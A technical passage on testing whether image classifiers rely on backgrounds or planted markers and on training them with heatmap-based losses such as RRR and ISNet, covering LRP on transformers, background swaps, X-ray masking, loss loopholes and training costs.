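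### Networks without plain ReLUs

LRP-0 equals Gradient\*Input only if every nonlinearity's output-to-input ratio equals its slope. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and pass information between them, break this condition in three places.

The first is the activation function. LRP normally passes relevance through it unchanged, which amounts to using the ratio of output to input, while backpropagation uses the slope. These differ for the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that many transformers use. At an input of 1, the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. At −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the slope is −0.08, so even the signs differ. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan report that the LRP convention works in practice for GELUs.

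Layer normalisation causes a larger discrepancy. Unlike batch normalisation, it divides by the standard deviation of the current activations, so making all its inputs 10% larger leaves its output practically unchanged. The sum of the Gradient\*Input scores at its inputs measures, to first order, how the logit responds to such scaling, so the sum is practically zero however large the logit is. An LRP rule that passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged preserves the total.

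The third place is attention, the step in which patches exchange information. It multiplies values by weights that the network also computes from the image. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2, Gradient\*Input assigns 2 to the weight and 2 to the value, which adds up to twice the product. LRP needs a rule for dividing the product between them. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, gives half to each factor. Another option is to treat the attention weights as constants and give everything to the values, but the heatmap then leaves out how the image determined those weights.

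LRP settings that work on convolutional networks don't necessarily carry over to transformers. The supplement to the 2026 conference version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports occlusion-style curves averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images, in which faithfulness deteriorated on ResNet50, EfficientNet-V2-S and Swin-V2-Tiny when β was too high or γ too low. In an example on Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, γ = 10 was too low and γ = 1,000 was appropriate, whereas the VGG-16 recipe used values between 0.01 and 1. At γ = 1,000, LRP-γ is close to z+, so it is worth checking that a transformer's heatmaps for two different classes differ.

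## How to test whether a classifier depends on the background

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses the background is to change the background and see whether the predictions change. This doesn't require a heatmap. A developer can add an artificial marker to the training images, then mask or swap real backgrounds, and finally test the classifier on images from places that supplied no training images.

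### Planting a marker

Bassi and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG-19 to tell three dog breeds apart after adding a white shape to a corner of every training photograph. Pugs had a triangle at the top left, Tibetan mastiffs a circle at the bottom left, and Pekingese a square at the bottom right. They tested the network on three versions of 201 new photographs. The biased test set had the same marker for each breed as the training images, the standard set had no markers, and the deceiving set had every marker on the wrong breed, so a pug had the Pekingese square.

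| Test set | Macro-F1 | Correct out of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 0.926 | 192 |
| Standard | 0.419 | 89 |
| Deceiving | 0.071 | 10 |

The paper's text gives 0.546 for the standard set, but its results table gives 0.419. The table's figure is much closer to the share of correct answers, 89 of 201, or 44%.

The deceiving score is the most informative. The network got only 10 photographs right, whereas random guessing would get about 67, so it must have followed the markers even when the dogs' appearance pointed to a different class.

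As a baseline for the standard score, the same architecture trained without markers reached 0.556, because 240 training photographs are too few to learn much about dogs from scratch. Training with markers raised the score on images like those in training by 0.37 and lowered it on unmarked images by about 0.14. The network trained with markers had learned less about dogs, presumably because it could classify the training images by their markers.

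It takes all three sets to separate the possible explanations, as four idealised classifiers show:

| What the classifier does | Biased | Standard | Deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the dog | High | High | High |
| Uses the marker if there is one, otherwise the dog | High | High | Near 0 |
| Uses only the marker | High | Chance | Near 0 |
| Has learned nothing | Chance | Chance | Chance |

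A developer who compared only the biased and standard sets would miss the second classifier's dependence on the marker. Standard-set scores also hide a difference between the VGG-19 and a vision transformer that Bassi and colleagues trained on the same marked dogs. Both scored 0.419 on that set, but the transformer still scored 0.399 on the deceiving set, so the markers affected it much less.

Equal scores on all three sets can mean that the classifier ignores the marker or that it has learned very little. One face classifier, trained with a heatmap loss on Gradient\*Input, scored about 0.50 on every set. An ordinary network trained without markers reached 0.80, so the equal scores are not a sign of success.

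The standard test set isn't always neutral, either. In the face experiment, a triangle appeared in every image of a smiling person and in no others, so its absence was a cue for "not smiling". Every smiling face in the unmarked test set therefore had a misleading background. The ordinary DenseNet121 scored 0.641 on that set, which probably understates what it had learned about faces.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) uses a finer measure, called the spurious score. It takes images that have no marker and that the classifier does not assign to the marker's class, adds the marker to each one, and calculates the share whose prediction switches to that class. This isolates the marker's effect because nothing else in the image changes.

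Planting a marker tests a training method, since the developer has to train a new network on marked images. It can't reveal which real backgrounds an existing classifier relies on. The shapes are also much simpler than most natural bias. They are bright, about 22 pixels wide and always in the same corner, and in the dog experiment they matched the label in every training image. A difference in contrast between two hospitals' images covers the whole picture and predicts the label less reliably. A training method that stops a network from relying on the triangle may therefore not stop it from relying on contrast.

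### Masking and swapping real backgrounds

The next step is to edit the backgrounds of real images and leave the object alone, but the editing itself damages the image. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by making two kinds of swap. They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects, and pasted each one onto a background from another image. The new background comes from the same class as the object in the Mixed-Same set and from a random class in the Mixed-Rand set.

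A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of Mixed-Same and 76.3% of Mixed-Rand. The 6-point gap between the two mixed sets measures reliance on the background's class. The 20-point drop from the originals to Mixed-Rand overstates that reliance, because 14 of those points are lost even when the new background belongs to the right class, due to rough edges, odd combinations or other side effects of the swap. For a ResNet50 trained on images from just the nine classes, the gap between the mixed sets was 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference between the two networks. Newer models may well have different gaps, but testing them requires the same Mixed-Same control.

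An average gap can also hide severe failures. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier predict the background's class.

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone, and these networks classified 40–50% of images correctly, against 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. Testing whether it does requires giving backgrounds to that classifier. When Xiao and colleagues tiled the background over the object, the ImageNet-trained ResNet50 classified 17.8% of images correctly and the nine-class one 43.6%.

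Recent studies replace the background in several ways so that the result does not depend on a single replacement. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, on white, and on random noise that, like natural photographs, has more coarse structure than fine detail. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images that have the same object in the same position, and repeats the comparison with the background neutralised. If a classifier's score falls on black but not on white or noise, the drop is more likely due to the black than to the missing background.

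Masking tests also need a control. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) blacks out the rectangle that a radiologist drew around a finding, then blacks out a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, either in the farthest corner or at the mirrored position on the other side of the chest. If the model's answer changes wherever the rectangle is placed, the change is weak evidence that the model relies on the region underneath.

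In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied masking to chest X-rays from PadChest, using DenseNet121 networks and five diagnoses. For every diagnosis, networks trained on full images did better on X-rays without lungs than on X-rays with only lungs. Some of this may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart lies outside the lung mask, and so can the fluid of a pleural effusion. So they also had a radiology resident read 75 of the images under the different masks, to find out what a person could still diagnose. The lungs-only images also looked unlike anything the networks had seen in training. Scores came close to the full-image level only after the researchers widened the visible area considerably, which could mean that the networks used tissue near the lungs or that the wider images looked more normal.

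A mask can also reveal the shape of what it hides. Masking the lungs along their edge leaves a lung-shaped hole, and Dack and Dai found that lung outlines alone can identify an X-ray's source. Sourget and colleagues removed this clue by blacking out the whole rectangle around the lungs. Networks trained and tested on the remaining image still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUC of 0.60, so the margins of the image contain predictive information beyond those three facts.

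The same procedure gave a more reassuring result on photographs of the retina, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. Networks trained and tested on images with the disc removed had an AUC of 0.58 when the removed area followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when it was a rectangle, both close to guessing. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full images. The dataset has only 1,345 images, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

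An unfamiliar image format can sharply lower a classifier's score, even if the classifier never learned to rely on the background. Bassi and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 on COVID-19 X-rays after a separate network had erased everything outside the lungs. Its macro-F1 was 0.645 on images prepared the same way but 0.217 on unedited images. The classifier had hardly seen a background in training, so it could not have learned to associate real background features with diseases. A fall in score after masking therefore doesn't prove shortcut learning unless a control mask of similar size leaves the score intact.

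### Testing on new sources

Testing on images from new hospitals can expose shortcuts that nobody thought to mask or mark. In the tuberculosis experiment by Bassi and colleagues, the ordinary DenseNet121 had a macro-F1 above 0.985 on new images from its training sources, but 0.566 on X-rays from Montgomery County in the United States and Shenzhen in China. Each place supplied both healthy and tuberculosis images, so knowing an image's source was little help in diagnosing it.

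The outside test for COVID-19 was less well controlled because the classes still came from different sources, although these were not the training sources. The COVID-19 images came from the Valencia region of Spain, the pneumonia images from the NIH, and the healthy ones from Montgomery County and Shenzhen. A shortcut learned in training could keep working if, for example, the Spanish equipment resembled the Italian equipment used for the COVID-19 training images. The DenseNet121 still did badly, with a macro-F1 of 0.546. It labelled 608 of the 1,295 pneumonia images as COVID-19 and only 381 correctly.

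A drop on outside data has other possible causes, and the simplest is label shift, a change in how common each class is. A classifier that recognises 90% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones has an F1 score of 0.90 for the disease if half of the patients are sick. If only a tenth are sick, it still recognises each group equally well, but it produces as many false alarms as correct detections, and its F1 score falls to 0.64. The AUC doesn't depend on how common each class is, so reporting it next to F1 is useful. In the tuberculosis experiment the outside AUC was low too, so label shift can't explain that failure.

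Differences in the patients or in the meaning of the labels can also affect the AUC. The healthy people in the tuberculosis training set were 52 years old on average, compared with 36 in the outside set. The training cases also came from a programme that concentrates on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Such differences can lower the AUC even when the background has no effect. Comparing two classifiers on the same outside images is safer than interpreting one classifier's drop, because the patients and labels are the same for both. If the classifiers differ only in how training treated the background, a large gap between their AUCs is hard to attribute to the test set.

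### What a heatmap adds

These tests can show that a classifier depends on something it shouldn't, but they often can't identify what that is. A heatmap can suggest where to look. For example, the COVID-19 system that erased backgrounds had a tuberculosis counterpart that scored only 0.576 on outside images, even though the erasing worked well. Its LRP heatmaps had high scores along the borders of the lungs and in the uniform black area around them. Bassi and colleagues concluded that the classifier may have learned from the shape and position of the lungs. Blurring the borders did not improve the outside scores, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

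In that case the researchers already knew that something was wrong. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether heatmaps can reveal a problem to someone who doesn't already know about it. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Some networks had learned the planted cue (spurious score above 0.85) and others had not (below 0.1). They tested heatmaps from input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so the results don't directly cover LRP or Grad-CAM.

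On images with a tag, the heatmaps highlighted the tag both for networks that relied on it and for networks that did not. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal map showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. For input gradients on dog images, the average was 0.71 for the networks that used the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. A heatmap cannot highlight the cue on images that lack it, so someone who inspects only such images has little chance of finding it.

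They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for classifiers that relied on a planted cue.

| What participants saw | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
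| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad made people more doubtful of the classifier, but not enough to reject it, and a warning about possible cues did not change the median. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names, led people to reject the classifier, and only after the warning.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for cues nobody knows in advance. It compares the explanations of networks with and without a shortcut. A measurable difference shows that the explanations contain a usable signal, but a developer usually has only one classifier and no shortcut-free version to compare it with. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, still describes shortcuts, especially complicated ones, as challenging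 to detect with standard explanation software, and notes that deciding which features are spurious takes knowledge of the subject.

Heatmaps are more useful for finding image regions to test by other means. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups the maps of many images to find recurring regions, then intervenes on those regions in the trained model to see whether its performance changes. For a suspected marker, Adebayo and colleagues advise making heatmaps of images that contain it, for the class it accompanies. Swapping the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, or deleting it then shows whether the classifier depends on it.

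### How much background is too much

Some developers go further and grade a classifier by the share of its heatmap that falls on the background. Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on computer-generated traffic signs in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) had checked the realism of the rendering software against photographs of real signs. Three of the six datasets show each of the 82 kinds of sign where German traffic rules make it likely, so a wildlife warning has countryside behind it, while the other three use random surroundings. The datasets in each group of three differ in how much the camera angle varies.

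Sielemann and colleagues trained three architectures on each dataset and measured how much of the positive heatmap score fell on the sign. They used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP, which estimates the importance of image patches by hiding many combinations of them. Training with informative backgrounds lowered the sign's share in seven of nine comparisons for Grad-CAM and eight of nine for Kernel SHAP, so the share responds to the correlation, but not reliably. For ConvNeXt-Small with a fixed camera angle, the share rose under one method and fell under the other. The heatmaps came from a single trained network per condition, so some differences may reflect its random starting weights.

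The sign's share of the heatmap was a poor guide to accuracy. For ConvNeXt-Tiny with a fixed camera angle, informative training backgrounds reduced the sign's share in Grad-CAM from 0.82 to 0.69, but accuracy on random backgrounds only fell from 99.80% to 99.75%. The signs were so easy to recognise that the background could hardly change an answer, and it might have had more influence in a harder task. Architecture affected the heatmaps more than the backgrounds did. With random backgrounds and a fixed angle, the sign's share was 0.92 for ResNet50 and 0.55 for ConvNeXt-Small, though both were right about 99.8% of the time. No single cut-off for the share could separate good classifiers from bad ones across these architectures.

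Some of the score outside the sign may be a by-product of recognising the sign itself. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the sign's share in the Kernel SHAP maps rose by 0.03 to 0.08. They argue that a network that has to tell triangles from circles needs some of the pixels just beyond the sign's edge to detect where the sign ends.

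## How to train a classifier on its own heatmaps

Training on heatmaps adds a term to the ordinary classification loss that penalizes background influence. The form of this penalty matters because a network can lower a badly designed one without relying less on the background.

### The training loop

The methods in this section repeat the same steps for each small batch of training images:

1. Load the images, their labels and their foreground masks. If the software rotates, shifts or flips an image to vary the training data, it must do the same to the mask.
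2. Run the forward pass and compute the classification loss from the predictions and labels.
3. Compute one or more heatmaps per image from the current weights.
4. Compare each heatmap with the mask and compute the heatmap loss.
5. Combine the two losses into a weighted sum.
6. Compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the network's weights, and update the weights.

Step 6 only works if the heatmap is differentiable. An input gradient is a derivative with respect to the pixels, and the update needs the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose a background pixel $x$ affects the logit through two weights, so that $y=w_2w_1x$. Its input gradient is $w_1w_2$. If the heatmap loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$, its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_1w_2^2$, and the update moves $w_1$ towards zero. PyTorch and similar libraries can compute such derivatives because they can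 record a backward pass and differentiate it. LRP consists of the same kinds of operations, so these libraries can differentiate its heatmaps too.

The masks don't have to be drawn by hand. For the X-rays, Bassi and colleagues used a network trained in an earlier study to outline lungs. The dog photographs came with rectangles around the dogs, and a general-purpose program called DeepMAC turned these into outlines.

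A mistake in a mask trains the classifier to use or ignore the wrong parts of the image. The lung masks leave out the area where the lungs overlap the heart. This is reasonable for pneumonia, but it would penalise a classifier for using the heart region to diagnose an enlarged heart. Bassi and colleagues' loss allows a different mask for each class, which would avoid this problem.

### Right for the Right Reasons

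Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised the background part of the input gradient. Their method, RRR for short, minimises

$$L=-\sum_n\ln P_{n,t_n}+\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_i\Big((1-M_{ni})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln P_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

where $P_{nk}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ for image $n$, $t_n$ is the correct class, $K$ is the number of classes, and $M_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ is in the foreground and 0 if it is in the background. The first sum is the usual classification loss. The second squares the gradient at every background pixel, and the third discourages large weights $\theta_j$. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much each penalty counts.

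The loss does not constrain gradients in the foreground. Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients there, but the gradient at a relevant pixel should often be small when the classifier predicts with high confidence, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

The heatmap in RRR explains the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes. It needs only one backward pass, and Ross and colleagues found it slightly more stable than using the predicted class alone. In terms of the logits, the derivative at a pixel is

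$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k\ln P_k=\sum_k(1-KP_k)\,\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The factors $1-KP_k$ add up to zero, so a background feature that raises every logit equally is not penalized. This is right, because such a feature doesn't change any probability.

RRR can also work when only some images have masks. In one experiment, 5-by-5-pixel images could be classified by either of two rules. Masks on about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made the network switch from the rule it normally learned to the other one. Fifty masks were enough if every batch included masked images. The networks had two hidden layers of 50 and 30 units, so the results are weak evidence of how many masks a DenseNet121 would need.

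For data without masks, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of classifiers. They train the first, mark the inputs with the largest gradients (typically at least 67% of the maximum), and train a second with a penalty on large gradients for those inputs. Repeating this produces classifiers that rely on different features, and someone who knows the subject can choose among them.

### The ISNet loss

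Bassi and colleagues call a classifier trained on LRP heatmaps an implicit segmentation neural network, or ISNet, because it learns to separate foreground from background without ever outputting a mask. Its loss is

$$L_{IS}=(1-P)\,L_C+P\,(w_1L_1+w_2L_2)$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss, $L_1$ penalises the background and $L_2$ controls the overall size of the foreground scores. The weight $P$, written without a subscript, lies between 0 and 1 and is not a class probability.

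To get $L_1$, the software takes these steps for each heatmap:

1. Replace every score by its absolute value, so that evidence for and against the class counts equally.
2. Divide the map by its average over the foreground. A score of 1 now means "as influential as the average foreground pixel".
3. Set the foreground to zero, leaving only the background.
4. Sort the values from largest to smallest, $V_1\ge V_2\ge\dots$, and take a weighted average $r=\sum_i d^iV_i\big/\sum_i d^i$, with $d$ between 0 and 1.
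5. Compute $-\ln\big(1-\frac{r}{r+E}\big)$, where $E$ is a constant, normally 1.

Step 4 treats each colour channel separately, and $L_1$ is the average result over all channels, classes and images. Bassi and colleagues describe the last step as a cross-entropy with a target of zero, which simplifies to $\ln(1+r/E)$. This loss starts at zero and rises more and more slowly as the background score $r$ increases.

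Step 4 determines how much a small marker matters. With $d=1$, $r$ is the plain average over the image, and with $d=0$ it is the single highest value. Suppose a 224-by-224 image has a square marker 22 pixels wide, each marker pixel has the same influence as the average foreground pixel, and the rest of the background has none.

| $d$ | Pooled score $r$ | $L_1$ (with $E=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0096 | 0.0096 |
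| 0.999 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 0.996 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The marker has almost no effect on a plain average over 50,000 pixels. Lowering $d$ increases its effect, but Bassi and colleagues warn that training becomes less stable. This is expected, since a low $d$ bases the loss on a few extreme pixels, and in a noisy heatmap these may be different pixels after every update.

The other term uses the total absolute foreground relevance before any normalisation, $g=\sum_iM_i|H_i|$, where $H_i$ is the heatmap score of pixel $i$:

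$$L_2=\begin{cases}(C_1-g)^2/C_1^2 & \text{if } g<C_1\\ 0 & \text{if } C_1\le g\le C_2\\ (g-C_2)^2/C_1^2 & \text{if } g>C_2\end{cases}$$

As long as $g$ stays between $C_1$ and $C_2$, this term has no effect.

### Shrinking or inflating the whole map

In a small example, the logit $y=4x_f+2x_b$ depends on one foreground pixel and one background pixel, both equal to 1. Input gradients, Gradient\*Input and LRP-0 all give a heatmap of 4 on the foreground and 2 on the background. The table compares this heatmap with three altered versions, using $d=0$, $E=1$, $C_1=1$ and $C_2=5$. The squared penalty stands in for RRR and, for simplicity, applies to the logit's own heatmap.

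| Map | Foreground | Background | Squared penalty | $L_1$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Everything scaled by 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Foreground inflated | 400 | 2 | 4 | 0.005 | 156,025 |
| Background removed | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the original map, step 2 divides 2 by 4, so $r=0.5$ and $L_1=\ln1.5\approx0.405$. Scaling the map doesn't change this ratio, so $L_1$ stays the same, but the squared penalty falls by 99%.

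That fall is misleading because shrinking every logit to a tenth of its size keeps their order, so the classifier gives the same answer for every image and the background matters exactly as much as before. The shrinking raises the classification loss, but only slightly. If the only competing class has a logit of 0, the probability of the correct class drops from 99.8% to 64.6% and the classification loss rises by 0.435. The squared penalty falls by 3.96, so shrinking lowers the total loss whenever $\lambda_1$ exceeds about 0.11.

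Removing the background's influence would lower the loss even more, but may be much harder to learn than shrinking everything. Bassi and colleagues found that raising $\lambda_1$ reduced RRR's heatmap loss but did not necessarily reduce shortcut learning much. They suspect that noisy gradients in deep networks make it hard to target the background selectively. The division in step 2 of the ISNet loss removes the reward for shrinking, and $L_2$ adds a penalty for it.

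Dividing by the foreground creates the opposite problem, because a network can lower $L_1$ by inflating the foreground scores. It can do this without changing the logit by giving neighbouring pixels large scores of opposite sign, in a chessboard pattern. Suppose a network adds the term $100(x_1-x_2)$ to the logit, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are adjacent foreground pixels. If both have a brightness of 0.5, the term is zero, but the pixels score +50 and −50. Step 1 removes the signs, so the foreground average rises and the background looks less important by comparison, even though its effect on the logit is unchanged.

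The upper limit $C_2$ limits this but doesn't fully prevent it. In the later work on Faster ISNet, Bassi and colleagues allow $C_2$ to be up to 25 times $C_1$, so a network could move from the bottom of the range to the top and cut $r$ to a twenty-fifth of its value without any penalty from $L_2$.

The squared term also produces very large gradients when $g$ is far above $C_2$, as it can be early in training. The Faster ISNet version replaces the square with $1+g-(C_1+C_2)$ once $g$ exceeds $C_1+C_2$. For the inflated map in the table, $L_2$ falls from 156,025 to 395, and its slope falls from 790 to 1.

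### Evidence against the other classes

The winning class's heatmap doesn't show a marker that works by lowering the other classes' logits. Suppose the logits for "pug" and "mastiff" are both 2 without a marker, and the marker lowers the mastiff logit to −1. The classifier now picks "pug", but the marker scores zero on the pug heatmap and −3 on the mastiff heatmap. Penalising only the winning class's heatmap during training would therefore not stop the classifier from using the marker this way.

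Bassi and colleagues therefore compute a map for every class and penalise negative background scores as heavily as positive ones. This is stricter than necessary, since it also penalises a background feature that raises all the logits equally. The main drawback is the computation needed for so many maps.

### Flat responses

Both losses can also miss a marker where the network's response is flat, as in the earlier example with two inputs. Suppose part of the network computes

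$$t(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-\tfrac12\big)$$

for a background pixel $x$ and adds the result to the logit. The response rises until the pixel is half bright and is flat from there on. A white marker adds 0.5 to the logit compared with a black background, but the slope at white is zero. The input gradient and Gradient\*Input are therefore zero as well. LRP-ε with $\varepsilon=0.01$ gives $1/1.01-0.5/0.51$, or about 0.01.

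If these two ReLUs are in the first layer, the z-B rule gives the pixel its full 0.5, because the rule leaves the biases out of the division. If they are in a later layer, z-B receives only the 0.01 and passes that on. None of the other safeguards helps, since the score is close to zero in every map.

Varied backgrounds make this harder to exploit. In an image with a dark grey pixel in the same place, the slope there is 1, so the loss penalises that slope. But if that corner is always either black or white, as it might be in X-rays with a printed letter, the slope never appears in training and the loss can't penalise it.

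### Fewer maps per image

Bassi and colleagues proposed three faster versions of ISNet, together called Faster ISNet, which need only one or two maps per image instead of one for every class.

Starting LRP from all the logits at once takes less computation than making a separate map for each, but the resulting joint map is the sum of the separate maps, so scores can cancel. If a marker contributes +3 to one logit and −3 to another, its joint score is zero, although it has widened the gap between the two logits by 6.

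The Dual version penalises two joint maps, one made with LRP-ε and the other with z+, which passes on only positive contributions, so nothing can cancel in its map. Bassi and colleagues argue that clearing the z+ map's background removes the positive background influence, so that any negative influence then stands out in the LRP-ε map. The z+ rule's insensitivity to the chosen class matters less here than in an ordinary heatmap, since a joint map isn't meant to single out a class.

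Their argument has a gap, because two negative steps in a row can have a positive effect. Suppose a hidden unit computes $h=\mathrm{ReLU}(2f-m)$ from a foreground pixel $f$ and a marker pixel $m$, both equal to 1, so $h=1$. Class A's logit contains $-h$ and class B's contains $+h$. Without the marker, $h$ would be 2, so the marker raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1. In the joint LRP-ε map, $h$ receives −1 from A and +1 from B, which practically cancel. In the z+ map, $h$ receives relevance from B but passes all of it to $f$, because the marker's contribution to $h$ is negative. Neither map shows the marker. In the published tests, the Dual version was equally accurate with and without planted markers, so training apparently did not produce this arrangement there.

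The Selective version makes one map per image, for the quantity $\ln\big(P_c/(1-P_c)\big)$ of the class $c$ with the lowest logit. Early in training, the highest probability is often near 50%, which makes this quantity close to zero and its map nearly empty, while the lowest probability is usually well below 50%. For numerical stability, LRP-Flex adds 0.01 to both $P_c$ and $1-P_c$ before taking logarithms.

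The gradient of that quantity equals the gradient of the lowest logit minus an average of the other logits' gradients, weighted in proportion to their classes' probabilities. When the classifier is confident, the map therefore mostly contrasts the most likely class with the least likely one. At a tie between two leading classes, a marker that raises one logit and lowers the other by the same amount cancels out. This also happens in RRR. With three classes at probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the factors $1-KP_k$ are −0.5, −0.5 and 1, so the loss doesn't penalize such a marker for the first two classes. At probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the same marker has a net factor of −2.91. Cancellation is therefore only a partial loophole, because it doesn't occur on images the network classifies with confidence.

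The Stochastic version picks one logit at random for each image and computes an ordinary LRP map for it. The highest logit has a 50% chance of being picked, and the others share the rest equally. If every logit were equally likely, the highest would rarely be picked. In an experiment with 120 dog breeds and 80 training images per breed, once the classifier was accurate, a uniform choice would pick the highest logit less than once per breed, on average, in each pass through the data. The 50% rule picks it about 40 times.

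Any particular losing class still has only a 0.42% chance of being mapped for a given image in each pass, which averages less than one map per image over 200 passes. The method therefore depends on the marker having a similar effect in many images, so that penalising it in some also removes its effect in the rest. A printed number in a fixed corner meets this condition better than a background cue that varies from image to image.

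### Supervising intermediate layers

LRP produces a relevance map at every layer on its way back to the pixels. In a technique they call LRP deep supervision, Bassi and colleagues select some of these maps, shrink the foreground mask to the size of each one, and apply the same heatmap loss there. They reason that the last part of a network is easier to train to ignore the background than the whole network, and that once it does, the next larger part becomes easier to train.

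In a ResNet50, they supervise six maps: one at the image, one at the input of each of the four main stages, and one just before the final averaging. They choose points that no skip connection bypasses, so that information can't travel around the supervised layer. They sort the six losses from largest to smallest and take a weighted average in which each weight is 0.7 times the previous one, so the largest loss gets 34% of the weight and the smallest 6%.

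Deep supervision assumes that positions in a late layer correspond to positions in the image. The input-level map doesn't rely on this assumption and remains part of the loss. On the 120 dog breeds, deep supervision improved the Selective and Stochastic versions but hardly changed the Dual version, which already learned well without it.

### Choosing the weights

Validation images from the same source are a poor guide to the loss weights, because they reward a classifier for using the background bias.

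Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the classification and heatmap terms are about the same size at the start of training. In their tests, a value 10 times higher or lower made little difference, but a much higher one reduced the network's accuracy to chance. They mostly used $\lambda_1=1000$.

That number doesn't carry over to larger images. If the same influence is spread over 64 times as many pixels, as in the earlier comparison of image sizes, the sum of the squared gradients falls by a factor of 64, and $\lambda_1$ has to be 64 times larger to compensate. The right value also depends on the network. For tuberculosis X-rays, Bassi and colleagues needed a $\lambda_1$ of 100 million to get RRR's best results on outside images.

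For ISNet, the settings that matter most are $P$ and $d$. A low $P$ leaves the background influence in place, and a high $P$ makes the network learn the classes more slowly. Bassi and colleagues choose both settings without images from outside hospitals, by planting an artificial marker in the training images and validating on images that lack it. In the Faster ISNet experiments, the chosen $P$ was 0.7 for COVID-19, 0.8 to 0.9 for dogs and 0.9 to 0.95 for handwritten digits. This procedure finds settings that stop the network from relying on the planted marker, but a fainter or more diffuse natural bias may need different ones.

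The limits $C_1$ and $C_2$ come from an ordinary classifier with the same backbone. In the procedure of Bassi and colleagues, it trains for a few passes through the data (they used four), and during one more pass the software records the total absolute relevance of every heatmap. If these totals have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$C_1=\max\big(\tfrac{\mu}{5},\ \mu-3s\big),\qquad C_2=\min\big(25\,C_1,\ \mu+3s\big)$$

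With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the range is 2 to 22. The totals cover the whole map, not just the foreground, because ISNet training is meant to move relevance into the foreground. The range must be recomputed for a different backbone or kind of heatmap, and separately for each layer under deep supervision. The remaining weights need little tuning. Most experiments used $w_1=1$ and $w_2=3$, and setting both to 1 gave similar results in preliminary tests.

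### What training costs

Heatmap training is slow because each step needs an extra backward pass for every map and must then differentiate through that pass. With three classes and about 24,000 training images, one epoch took 240 seconds for an ordinary DenseNet121, 900 for RRR and 1,300 for the original ISNet.

The number of classes makes a much bigger difference. Bassi and colleagues timed DenseNet121 networks on 13,932 images, using a graphics card with 10 GB of memory. The times in the table did not depend on the number of classes.

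| Training method | Minutes per pass | With deep supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | – |
| Stochastic | 5 | 9 |
| Selective | 5 | 10 |
| Dual | 13 | 26 |

At these speeds, 200 passes take about 16 hours for the Stochastic and Selective versions. The original ISNet would need 26 hours for 2 classes, 100 hours for 10 classes and about 440 days for 1,000. With about 10 or more classes, the maps for even a single image no longer fit into memory together, so the software has to compute them one at a time. For two or three classes, though, the original ISNet is no slower than the Dual version, and it avoids the cancellation problems of the versions that need less computation.

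The extra computation is needed only during training. A system that uses a second network to erase the background before classification takes less computation to train but more to use. On the same graphics card, an ISNet built on DenseNet121 processed 353 images per second, compared with 207 for the two-network system, and had 8 million parameters instead of 39 million.

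## How training on Grad-CAM can hide dependence on the background

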